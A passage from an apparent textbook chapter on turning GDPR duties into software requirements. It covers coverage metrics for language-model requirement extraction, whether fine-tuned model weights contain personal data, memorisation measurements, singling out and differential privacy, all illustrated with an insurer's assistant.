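The main difficulty is that many data protection rules require someone to weigh competing interests. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (2021), describe the typical legal answer as "yes, but" or "no, but". Whether a measure is adequate depends on the circumstances, purposes and risks, so several different implementations can be right. For example, an insurer suing a plumber may keep a claims note if the note is "necessary" for the legal claim, but a program cannot work that out from the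 file's name or date.

Writing the law in formal logic doesn't resolve its ambiguity. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos note, in work on the GDPR, that whoever writes the formulas may be interpreting the law in advance. Legal experts therefore need to check the formulas, but few are likely to know the notation. It helps to keep each interpretation in plain language beside the code, where a lawyer can challenge it.

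Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues argue that any encoding of data protection law will be imperfect, but that this does not make it a failure. They propose "softcoding", which keeps the values that determine a decision, such as thresholds and conditions, separate from the rest of the program so that people can inspect and change them. The insurer's ten days would then be a setting linked to the record of the head of legal's decision, instead of being hard-coded in the deletion program. If a court later held that ten days was too long, the insurer could change the setting without rewriting the program.

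The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Koops and Leenes themselves point out that a system with explicit, separate rules on data handling is more flexible than one with the rules built in. Their argument is convincing against software meant to guarantee compliance, but it does not justify leaving a deadline or a deletion function out of the code. If the insurer relied on a good mindset alone, it would also have nothing to test, and Article 5 requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

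Softcoding makes an interpretation easy to correct, but it can't show whether the interpretation is right, and some terms can't be stored as a setting. The insurer can store "ten days" as a number, but a lawyer has to decide what is "necessary for a legal claim", and the software can request and record that decision. Softcoding also makes it easy to introduce errors. If someone in the IT department changed 10 days to 100 during a busy month, the system would still pass a test that read its deadline from the same setting. The insurer should therefore require the head of legal to approve any change to the number, and the test should take its deadline from the approved record.

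## Extracting requirements with language models and measuring coverage

The methods described so far need people who can read both statutes and software designs, and few companies have many such people. A language model can draft requirements from a law in minutes. A reviewer can check each drafted requirement fairly easily by comparing it with its source, but checking that the list is complete is harder because there is no draft to compare when the model misses a requirement.

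### Three references for coverage

Coverage is the share of a reference set that a catalogue accounts for:

coverage = items in the reference set that the catalogue accounts for ÷ all items in the reference set

The figure means little until someone names the reference set. Three are useful for a privacy catalogue.

| Reference set | What the reviewer counts | What the figure can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
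| Clauses of the law | Paragraphs that call for a software requirement and have at least one | Details missing from the requirement, and duties explained only in other sources |
| An expert list | Requirements on the list that the catalogue matches | Anything the experts missed |
| The system's data flows | Movements of personal data into, within and out of the system that the catalogue deals with | Duties that don't depend on a particular flow, such as appointing a data protection officer |

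Suppose the insurer has two draft catalogues of erasure requirements. A lawyer wrote the first from the GDPR, and it covers all six relevant paragraphs: Articles 12(3), 12(4), 17(1), 17(2), 17(3) and 19. However, its deletion requirement mentions only the training set, which is one of the six places listed earlier that data flows into, so the insurer would leave claims notes in the retrieval store. Engineers wrote the second catalogue from an inventory of the assistant. It covers all six flows, from the training set to stored inferences, but cites only Article 17(1). The insurer would find every copy but might delete the legal file and never reply to the customer.

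A coverage figure also depends on the rule for deciding whether a requirement covers a legal provision. For example, "The system shall delete data on request" includes the main action in Article 17(1) but none of its six grounds for erasure. A lenient reviewer would count the paragraph as covered and a strict one would not, so a report should state which rule the reviewer used.

### GPT-4o against the expert list

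Abualhaija and colleagues measured coverage against the 108 access and portability requirements their experts had written. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, generate its own requirements from the same legal sources. A legal expert then graded each generated requirement and matched it to the expert list.

| | Access | Portability |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements generated | 22 | 14 |
| Duplicates among them | 8 | 4 |
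| Correct | 14 | 5 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 7 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 2 |
| Expert requirements matched | 16 of 61 (26%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |

The researchers report an accuracy of 81.8% for the right of access and 85.7% for the right to portability, counting partly correct requirements as successes. If only fully correct ones count, the order reverses, and accuracy falls to 64% for access and 36% for portability. The grading was also lenient. A requirement written from the customer's point of view instead of the system's still counted as correct, and one that left out part of the legal rule could count as partly correct.

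Accuracy is the share of a model's requirements that are correct, so leaving requirements out doesn't lower it. Coverage is the share of the list of expected requirements that the model produced. A model that wrote only one requirement, a correct one for access, would be 100% accurate but cover less than 2% of the list. Duplicates don't lower accuracy either, because a correct requirement that appears twice counts as two successes.

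Measured coverage depends just as much on the choice of denominator. The 16 access requirements that GPT-4o matched all came from the GDPR, particularly Article 15. They make up 26% of the full expert list but 48% of the 33 requirements the experts drew from the GDPR. If all 16 came from Article 15, they would be 89% of the 18 requirements drawn from that article. A software vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, so a buyer should ask for the list used to calculate the percentage.

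### Why retrieving more sources did not help much

Coverage was low even though the researchers gave the model passages from guidelines, court judgments and academic work as well as the GDPR. They used retrieval-augmented generation, which the insurer's assistant also uses to find claims notes. For each source, the software cut the text into overlapping chunks of 1,000 characters, compared them with a question, and copied the four closest chunks into the prompt. It then combined the results from all the sources.

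Three features of this design probably kept the output close to the GDPR. First, the prompt called for requirements "from GDPR" and included no instruction to derive any from a guideline. Second, the search used only one general question for each right, about its "technical requirements". A passage on when to supply a whole document, for example, may not resemble that question closely enough to be selected. Third, four chunks contain at most 4,000 characters, or roughly two pages, so the model's input left out most of a long guideline.

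The researchers did not test these explanations separately, but another of their experiments supports the first. They ran a second prompt, without retrieval, that explicitly asked for guidelines and case law. For portability, the model produced 11 requirements, seven of them fully correct, and matched six on the expert list, including some from the European Data Protection Board's guidelines. For access, however, half of its 12 requirements were incorrect. The researchers did not test this prompt with retrieval.

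Retrieval was still worth using. Without it, the original prompt produced ten access requirements, but none was fully correct and no legal reference supported its requirement. To get more from its sources, a team could ask a separate question about each part of a duty, such as identity checks, formats, deadlines and exceptions, or work through each guideline one section at a time.

### Reg2Req and the six missed clauses

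Nair and Anish measured coverage against the clauses of the law. Their tool, Reg2Req, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 in two stages. It first splits a law into numbered paragraphs, which they call clauses, and leaves out the recitals. The model then identifies the clauses that call for something a software system must do. In the second stage, it derives requirements from the selected clauses and explains them in plain language. The tool produced 448 requirements from the GDPR's 398 clauses.

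Six requirements engineers labelled the clauses by hand to provide the reference set. Against their labels, the first stage achieved a macro F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines precision, the share of selected clauses that belong there, with recall, the share of relevant clauses that the tool selected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A macro score calculates F1 once for the clauses that need a requirement and once for those that don't, then averages the two. It therefore doesn't tell a compliance team how many duties the tool missed, but other published figures do. The accuracy was 0.832, which means 331 correct decisions out of 398 and 67 errors. Nair and Anish report that 61 of the errors were false positives, clauses that the tool selected unnecessarily. The other six were clauses it missed. The published precision and recall fit only one complete breakdown:

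| | Engineers: needs a requirement | Engineers: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selected it | 106 | 61 | 167 |
| Tool rejected it | 6 | 225 | 231 |
| Total | 112 | 286 | 398 |

The tool therefore covered 106 of 112 relevant clauses, or 95%. By the same calculation, it made 113 errors in 574 clauses of the EU AI Act, all of them false positives, so it missed no relevant clauses. This is a strong result for a first pass. Reg2Req's coverage can't be compared directly with that of the system that covered 26% of the expert list, because selecting a clause is much easier than writing every requirement that experts derive from it.

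The false positives create work and can lead to bad requirements. Article 1(3) says that data protection must not be a reason to restrict the free movement of personal data within the EU. Reg2Req turned this into a requirement that the system shall not restrict the movement of personal data within the Union. An insurer that implemented this requirement literally could not stop an employee from sending claims notes to the wrong office in another member state.

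The six missed clauses are more dangerous because the tool derives no requirements from a clause it has rejected. Nair and Anish acknowledge that the tool does not flag these omissions and suggest that people could review borderline clauses.

### Completeness per clause and legal completeness

The same six engineers rated the derived requirements from 1 to 5. The GDPR requirements averaged 4.60 for completeness but only 3.74 for correctness. Correctness scores were lower mainly where a clause had exceptions or conditions, or granted a right without directly stating what a system must do.

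The engineers rated completeness one clause at a time, judging whether the requirements captured everything that clause implied, so the average score of 4.60 out of 5 does not mean that the catalogue is 92% complete. Reg2Req also reads each clause separately and doesn't look up the provisions it refers to. Requirements derived from Article 17(1) could therefore score 5 without any of the exceptions, which are in Article 17(3). The six missed clauses do not lower the average either, since they produced no requirements to rate.

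A legally complete set of requirements would include every duty that applies to the organisation, with all its conditions and exceptions, whichever provision or source they come from. A tool that reads only the GDPR could get the top score for every clause and still miss all the expert requirements that came from other sources.

Language models have also received high ratings on individual provisions in other fields. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had two language models turn Canadian food-safety provisions into test scenarios, each with a starting situation, an event and the expected result. Ten students with software training assessed 60 sets of scenarios, and 94.2% of their completeness ratings were in the top two categories. The students still reported occasional omissions and invented content in their comments.

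None of the engineers who assessed Reg2Req had formal legal training or previous experience with the GDPR. On 50 clauses that they all labelled, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only one engineer labelled each of the remaining clauses. The high agreement shows that they applied the instructions consistently, but not that a lawyer would have chosen the same labels. If the engineers and the tool both overlooked a duty, the study counted the tool's decision as correct. A lawyer might therefore find more or fewer missed clauses than the six the engineers found.

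Reg2Req's explanations could hide errors as well as reveal them. In a survey of 25 practitioners, confidence in acting on a requirement rose from 2.44 to 3.42 out of 5 after they read the explanation. They also spotted more problems, raising a concern in 59% of cases, up from 40%. But the engineers rated every explanation plausible, even though some of the requirements were wrong. The legal expert who graded GPT-4o's output also found all its reasons plausible, including those for incorrect requirements. A reviewer should therefore check the requirement against the law before reading the model's explanation.

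### Checking agreements and policies for missing provisions

Completeness is easier to measure when a law lists what a document must contain. Article 28 of the GDPR, for example, lists what a controller's contract with a processor must cover. The insurer needs such a contract, called a data processing agreement, with its cloud company.

Amaral, Azeem and colleagues (2022), in *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR*, worked with lawyers to write 45 requirements for these agreements. Their software, which predates the current generation of language models, breaks each sentence into parts such as the actor, action and object, then compares these with the parts of each requirement. In 30 real agreements, it found 618 of 750 missing or inadequate provisions, accepted the other 132 as satisfactory, and raised 76 false alarms.

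This approach can also detect incomplete provisions. In one example, an agreement requires the processor to help the controller report data breaches but doesn't specify to whom. Reporting to the regulator and telling the people affected are separate duties, so the sentence only partly satisfies two requirements, even though it would pass a check for the words "data breach" alone.

Azeem and Abualhaija (2023), in *A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs*, compared ten machine-learning methods on the same task. One of the two best had a recall of 96.6% and a precision of 69.8%. Lower precision gives a lawyer more false alarms to dismiss, but that is usually better than overlooking a missing provision. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) notes that this work considered only 20 of the original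 45 requirements (44%), so these scores do not cover the other 25.

The amount of text the software processes at once also affects the result. Older tools usually assess one sentence at a time, but a sentence such as "It shall do so within 24 hours" makes no sense alone. In *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models*, Hassaniahari (2026) tested several language models on data processing agreements and found that giving them whole paragraphs helped.

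*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with six specialised tools, mainly on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. The models matched or beat the tools on almost every task. But when they labelled statements about data collection and sharing in a separate set of policies, they found only about 71% of the statements human experts had marked. Some of the gap may reflect differences of opinion, because the models' scores were comparable to the agreement between human annotators.

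Omissions can also vary from one run to the next. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write data protection impact assessments, 20 times for each of four prompts. When the prompt quoted the GDPR's list of what an assessment must contain, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a consistency score of 0.51, where 1 means that every run contained the same fields. The score rose to 0.77 with a prompt that spelled out 21 required items. Claude's assessments were highly complete with every prompt, so inconsistent fields don't always mean missing content. Across the five models, though, the assessments included the mechanisms for ensuring compliance less than half the time on average, and some models often left out retention limits, the remaining risk or the controllers and processors.

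A detailed template helps, but a complete document can still be unusable. The same researchers had the models produce digital battery passports, which follow a fixed template. The models included nearly all the required information, but only 13 of 400 passports passed the full technical check. The insurer should likewise test separately whether a field is present and whether its contents are accurate.

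### Errors that recur in newer models

In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to three general-purpose systems and five assistants built or adapted for such work. GPT-5.5 with retrieval fully answered 89% of the questions. Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems, so marketing a product as a legal assistant is weak evidence of its quality.

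Answering questions is also easier than compiling a catalogue. A question about keeping logs already contains the hint that logs matter, but a model drafting a catalogue has to identify that duty without the hint. Even with this help, the systems made errors that also appear in the extraction studies.

**Unresolved references.** All eight systems were better at finding the right article than the right paragraph. GPT-5.5 with retrieval cited 98.5% of the expected articles and annexes but only 90.5% of the expected references once the paragraph had to match. This matters for trace links, because a link to "Article 17" doesn't distinguish the duty to erase from its exceptions. References to other laws also disappeared. One question concerned an article of the AI Act that lets providers use sensitive data to detect bias, subject to safeguards and data protection law. In 36 of 48 gradings, the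 answer failed to mention data protection law. (Each question had 48 gradings: eight systems, two test conditions and three gradings of each answer.)

**Models can drop conditions and exceptions.** Another question asked whether a company had to keep logs for a new use of an AI system that was not high-risk. The logging duty applies only to high-risk systems, but in 39 of 48 gradings the answer failed to make that clear. The best-scoring system said that the company must keep the logs for at least six months. Models can also miss conditions about time and place. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) show a model finding a company compliant because it had published its list of processors, without considering the law's conditions on timing. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared human and model readings of online shops' privacy policies and traced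 ten disagreements to problems such as rights from other laws or text that applied only to readers in certain regions.

**The wrong actor.** One question was about a gas supplier that fine-tunes a vendor's AI system and uses it under its own brand, much as the insurer does with its assistant. The expected answer listed the duties of both providers and deployers. The answer fell short in 39 of 48 gradings, and the best-scoring system left out the deployer's duties. Dal Pont and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had an open model identify who must fulfil each obligation. It was right for over 99% of the AI Act sentences they checked but only 74% of those from the GDPR. They suspect that the examples in their prompt, which came mainly from the AI Act, explain much of the difference. A team should retest a prompt before using it on another law.

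Some apparent errors are disagreements with the answer key. On the question with the most failures, the key required a clear "no", and the systems usually answered "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the key writer's preference.

### What a reviewer should sample

The rejected clauses deserve attention first, although reviewers naturally start with the extracted requirements. Suppose the insurer used Reg2Req and a reviewer checked a random 30 of the 231 rejected GDPR clauses. With six wrongly rejected clauses among the 231, the chance that the sample would contain none of them is about 43%. Reading all 231 is better, and a lawyer can do it fairly quickly because they only need to decide whether each clause creates a duty for the insurer.

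Random sampling works better for the 448 derived requirements, but it has limits too. If a reviewer checks 50 at random and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would leave some 25 faulty requirements in the catalogue. The insurer should combine a random sample with a full check of the places where errors tend to occur:

| What to check | How much | Main error it catches |
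|---|---|---|
| Clauses the tool rejected | All | Missing duties |
| Requirements from clauses with words such as "unless", "where" or "referred to in" | All | Dropped conditions and unresolved references |
| Provisions that limit other provisions, such as Article 17(3) | All | Exceptions attached to no requirement |
| The duty holder, compared with the source | All requirements from sentences that name no actor or grant a right, and a random sample of the rest | The wrong actor |
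| Differences between several runs of the same prompt | Every requirement that appears in only some runs | Unstable omissions |

These checks compare the catalogue only with the text of the law, so the insurer still needs the other two references. To produce an expert list, a lawyer could write the requirements for a single right before seeing the model's version, because reading a fluent draft makes it harder to notice what is missing. If the lawyer lists 40 requirements for the right of access and the draft includes only 12 of them, the insurer cannot rely on the draft for the other rights without a similar review.

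To check coverage of data flows, an engineer could create a test customer, send the assistant a question about a burst pipe, and follow the message through the prompt, the logs and any stored inference, then into the training set for the next fine-tuning run. At each stage, the engineer looks for the catalogue entries on access, correction, erasure and retention. If the message turns up in a debugging file that no entry covers, the catalogue has a gap that comparing it with the GDPR's text would not have revealed.

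## Deciding whether a trained model contains personal data

The insurer's catalogue still has an open entry, ERA-1.2, for the weights of its fine-tuned assistant. Before deciding how to erase a customer's data from the weights, the insurer has to find out whether they contain any. The GDPR's rights and duties apply to the weights only if they contain personal data. If they do, the customer's rights to see, correct and erase data extend to the model, and the insurer might have to report a data breach if a thief copied the weights.

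A model's weights contain no records to look up, and knowing how it was trained doesn't tell developers which conversations it memorised. They therefore have to measure what people can extract from the model, and the legal test determines what to measure.

### The European board's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it depends on the model. A model designed to provide data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is not anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person whose data the developers used:

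- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone would obtain the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

Both likelihoods depend on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, as in the *Breyer* case on IP addresses. The test covers every person, so a low average likelihood is not enough. If the insurer's model reveals one customer's address, the model fails the test, even if the other 49,999 customers are safe.

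A filter that blocks names in the assistant's answers can lower the second likelihood but not the first, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without the filter. The board accepts that a public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. The insurer's model falls in between, because customers can query it but only staff and the cloud company can reach the weights. The insurer must also consider unintended disclosure, such as theft.

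The controller has to supply the evidence. The board's list of evidence includes how the controller selected and filtered the training data, which privacy techniques it used, who tested the model and how, and the ratio of training data to weights. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the controller took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find a breach of the accountability principle. An insurer that never tested its model could therefore be in breach even if nobody had extracted personal data from it.

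The opinion also covers models that a company trained unlawfully, for example without a legal basis. An authority can impose a fine or order the company to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing part of the training set is not possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole set, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. Retraining may be an alternative. The effect on later use depends on what the model contains and who uses it:

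| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the company that trained it uses it | Authorities decide case by case. An order to delete the data would also prevent its later use |
| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | The second company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement |
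| The model was anonymous before anyone put it into use | None, if the company can demonstrate the anonymity. Authorities can still act on the training itself |

The insurer could be in the first two situations at once, because it is responsible for its own fine-tuning and uses weights from a developer whose training it did not control. Its catalogue therefore needs an entry for checking the developer's data sources.

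### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

Five months before the board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached a different conclusion in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which starts from how models process text. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". "Mü" can also begin *Mühe*, the German word for effort. Hamburg considers it a fact about language, not about Mia Müller, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. It argues that tokens and the learned relations between them do not point to a particular person or their property, unlike the items in the EU court's earlier cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers.

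This view has three practical consequences. Storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. People can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. Another company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully. Hamburg cites similar guidance from the Danish authority, which compared a model to a statistical report. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that a model could itself be personal data if it memorises personal data.

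The token argument shows that a model need not contain personal data, but it doesn't rule out that some models do. An ordinary text file also stores a name as numbers that appear in many other words. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Hamburg replies that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key restores the whole training set. That is true, but a single recovered claims note would be enough to identify a customer.

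Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. Data is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. HmbBfDI acknowledges that one research attack made 25 million queries for only $200, but points out that the researchers also had to compare the output with nine terabytes of training data. Outsiders seldom have such data, but the insurer holds all 200,000 of its training conversations and could check a suspicious answer with a text search.

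The insurer should follow the board's test and record that it rejected Hamburg's view. The board's opinion is newer, and supervisory authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of it. Germany's authorities, including Hamburg's, also jointly recommended in 2025 that developers deal with the model itself if it contains information that someone has a right to have erased.

### Whose means of identification count

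The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has not decided whether a language model contains personal data, but its 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* helps to settle whose ability to identify people matters. Commentators link this ruling on pseudonymised data to the proposed change in the definition of personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about this.

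According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. The comments that the SRB transferred to Deloitte may not be personal data in Deloitte's hands if Deloitte really cannot identify who wrote them. Whose viewpoint matters depends on the circumstances. For the duty to inform people, it is the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data, so the SRB had to tell people about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court was interpreting the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

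Suppose the insurer shares its fine-tuned weights with the university laboratory, and a researcher gets the model to produce the sentence "the pipe burst while I was at my sister's wedding". The laboratory may have no realistic way to find out who wrote it, while the insurer can easily identify the customer. By analogy with the ruling, the same weights could contain personal data for the insurer but not for the laboratory. The insurer would still have to tell customers about the sharing if it already planned to pass on data derived from their messages when it collected them.

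The Court also held that a comment expressing its author's opinion relates to that author, with no need to examine its content, purpose or effects. That holding weakens Hamburg's position where a model reproduces a customer's complaint in the customer's own words. It does not establish that the weights relate to anyone when nobody can recover such a passage from them.

### What recent measurements found

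The usual test for memorisation is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training set and check whether it continues with the exact words that followed. A match can mislead, because a capable model can also guess predictable text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages from after the training period, which the model could not have memorised.

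They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. After reading 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. Longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorisation. When the researchers required 50 matching tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the newer ones.

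Averages like these hide large differences between texts. The same researchers found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) summarises earlier estimates, which range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. The insurer therefore cannot infer from a published rate what its own model has memorised.

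#### Memorised text that nobody can extract

Much of the memorised text would never appear in practice. A model picks tokens partly at random, so a passage may appear on one attempt and not on the next. If the probability of producing it on each attempt is *p*, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sentence with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. For some memorised passages, the chance per attempt is so small that an attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need longer than the age of the universe to extract them. Cooper and colleagues found that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts.

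The legal test concerns reasonable means, so the smaller figure is closer to what a regulator would ask about. But it doesn't account for someone who has the weights and already suspects what a customer wrote. That person can calculate the probability of the suspected sentence directly, and an unusually high value would suggest that the sentence was in the training set, even if the model would almost never produce it.

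#### Names in medical records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the insurer's case. They fine-tuned several models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. Names appeared only in the input, and the models did not need to produce them. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and counted how often it completed the name correctly. In a second test, they also supplied the name's first letter.

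| Model | Correct names before and after fine-tuning | With the first letter supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 |

These counts include repeated names, and the 91 correct answers from Llama 3.2 1B covered only 15 different names. The records were private, so the correct answers before fine-tuning were probably guesses from the surrounding text. Fine-tuning increased the count for the smaller models when the researchers supplied a letter, but reduced it for the two largest. The table shows that leakage can happen, but not that fine-tuning always makes it worse.

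For the smallest model, how often a name appeared in the training set explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers recovered it. So the insurer can't assume that a customer whose name appears only once is safe.

#### Evidence that some leaks are guesses

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, are more sceptical about such leaks. They tested mGPT, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on email addresses and phone numbers from its training data in 32 languages. The model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the text that preceded them. Most successes came from prompts that contained strong clues, such as the person's name and employer, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When the researchers excluded these prompts, the rates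 fell almost to zero.

This is good evidence that many reported leaks are not memorisation, but weaker evidence that models are safe, because the tests covered one family of models and two kinds of data with recognisable formats. A customer's account of a burst pipe has no such format for a model to guess from. A correctly guessed address can also harm the customer as much as a memorised one. The EDPB recognises that someone may obtain personal data, accurate or not, from a model by statistical inference.

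### What a failed extraction test does not prove

A failed attempt to extract training data shows only that the method used did not work, and the EDPB accepts such results as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) planted artificial DNA sequences in the training data of a model called DNABERT-2 and could not get the model to reproduce them. Yet the model had retained something that the extraction test missed, because it predicted the planted sequences much better than new ones. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was at most 1.88 for the planted sequences and at least 2.51 for the new ones.

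The insurer can use Cooper and colleagues' comparison method. Its engineers would take the 200,000 training conversations and a set of similar conversations that customers started after the fine-tuning. They would turn off any output filter and calculate the probability that the model continues each conversation's opening with the real text. If that probability is higher for a training conversation than for nearly all the newer ones, the model has probably memorised it.

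The number of newer conversations limits how strict the test can be. With *N* of them, the engineers can certify a false-positive rate no lower than 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 1% requires at least 99. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) reports repeating some of its tests with 400 comparison texts, up from 48, to measure such rates more finely. A rate of 1% would still be too high for the insurer, because testing 200,000 conversations would produce about 2,000 false alarms even if the model had memorised nothing. With 9,999 newer conversations, the insurer could lower the rate to 0.01% and expect about 20 false alarms.

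Checking a sample of the training conversations would not be enough, because the board's test covers every person. Even a full check could miss personal data, because it starts each conversation only from its real opening, and another prompt might recover something that this one doesn't. Finding no matches therefore doesn't prove that the model is anonymous, though the insurer can treat a confirmed match as proof that the model needs an erasure procedure.

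### A mathematical version of "singling out"

A mathematical guarantee could cover attacks that nobody has tried, but to be useful in law it has to match a legal concept. Recital 26 of the GDPR gives "singling out" as one way to identify someone, but does not define it. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) proposes a definition for one kind of singling out, in which an attacker uses published information to find a description that fits exactly one record in the original data.

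Some of these descriptions succeed by luck. If a dataset holds 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with this probability:

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%

An attacker can describe exactly one person in a dataset by luck, without seeing any published data, so this alone can't count as a privacy failure. A very specific description, such as a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March, is much less likely to match someone by luck. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success with the best that someone could do without the published data, using equally specific descriptions. An attack counts as singling out only if the attacker does significantly better than that.

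K-anonymity, a common technique for releasing data, fails this test. It makes each record look the same as at least *k* − 1 others by removing details or replacing them with ranges. Suppose the insurer publishes a table with *k* = 5, and one group contains five customers aged 40 to 44 in the same small town who all claimed for a burst pipe in the same week. That description fits hardly anyone else. An attacker can add a condition that is true of about one person in five, such as a phone number ending in 0 or 1. The probability that the combined description fits exactly one of the five customers is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Without the table, the attacker would have almost no chance of isolating a customer with such a specific description.

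This result contradicts 2014 guidance in which the EU's data protection authorities concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out. The board still cited that guidance in its opinion on AI models, but has since written its own guidelines on anonymisation.

Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the result of a computation, does prevent this kind of singling out. To single someone out, an attacker needs a description that fits the data much better than it fits the wider population. If no single record can change the result much, the attacker can't use the result to find such a description.

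Cohen and Nissim regard passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, because an attacker might still link records or infer facts about someone. Their proof also assumes that the records are independent and that each person has at most one. The insurer's training set violates the last assumption, because it contains four conversations with the customer who had the burst pipe.

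### Differential privacy for a customer with four conversations

To train a model with differential privacy, the software limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to the updates. The guarantee compares two training sets, *x* and *x′*, that differ in one record. If *M* is the training procedure and *S* is any set of possible results, then:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

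Smaller values of epsilon (ε) give stronger protection. Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the protection fails. The following example omits δ.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its assistant with ε = 1 for each conversation. An attacker has a test that examines the weights and reports whether a particular conversation was in the training set. If the training set contained another conversation in its place, the test wrongly reports a match 1% of the time. If the conversation was there, the inequality limits correct detection to e¹ × 1%, or about 2.7% of the time, so the attacker learns very little from the test.

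But the customer wrote to the insurer four times. We can find the limit for all four conversations together by starting with a training set that contains none of them and swapping them in one at a time, each in place of someone else's. Each swap multiplies the limit by *e*.

| Customer's conversations in the training set | Highest possible detection rate, with 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
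| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | No useful limit, since the formula gives 148% |

These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker might be much less successful. But the guarantee does not rule out an attacker who detects the customer more than half the time. Four is also the average number of conversations per customer in the insurer's training set.

The GDPR protects people, so the insurer should treat all of a customer's conversations as one record and limit their combined influence on the weights. With ε = 1 per customer, the 2.7% limit applies however often the customer wrote. Per-customer protection usually requires more noise, which can make the assistant less accurate. It also may not fully protect other people whom customers mention. If three neighbours each complained about the same plumber by name, the plumber's data would be in three customers' records.

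Repeated training also weakens the protection. If the insurer fine-tunes another model on the same conversations next year with ε = 1 and keeps both models, the two ε values add up to 2.

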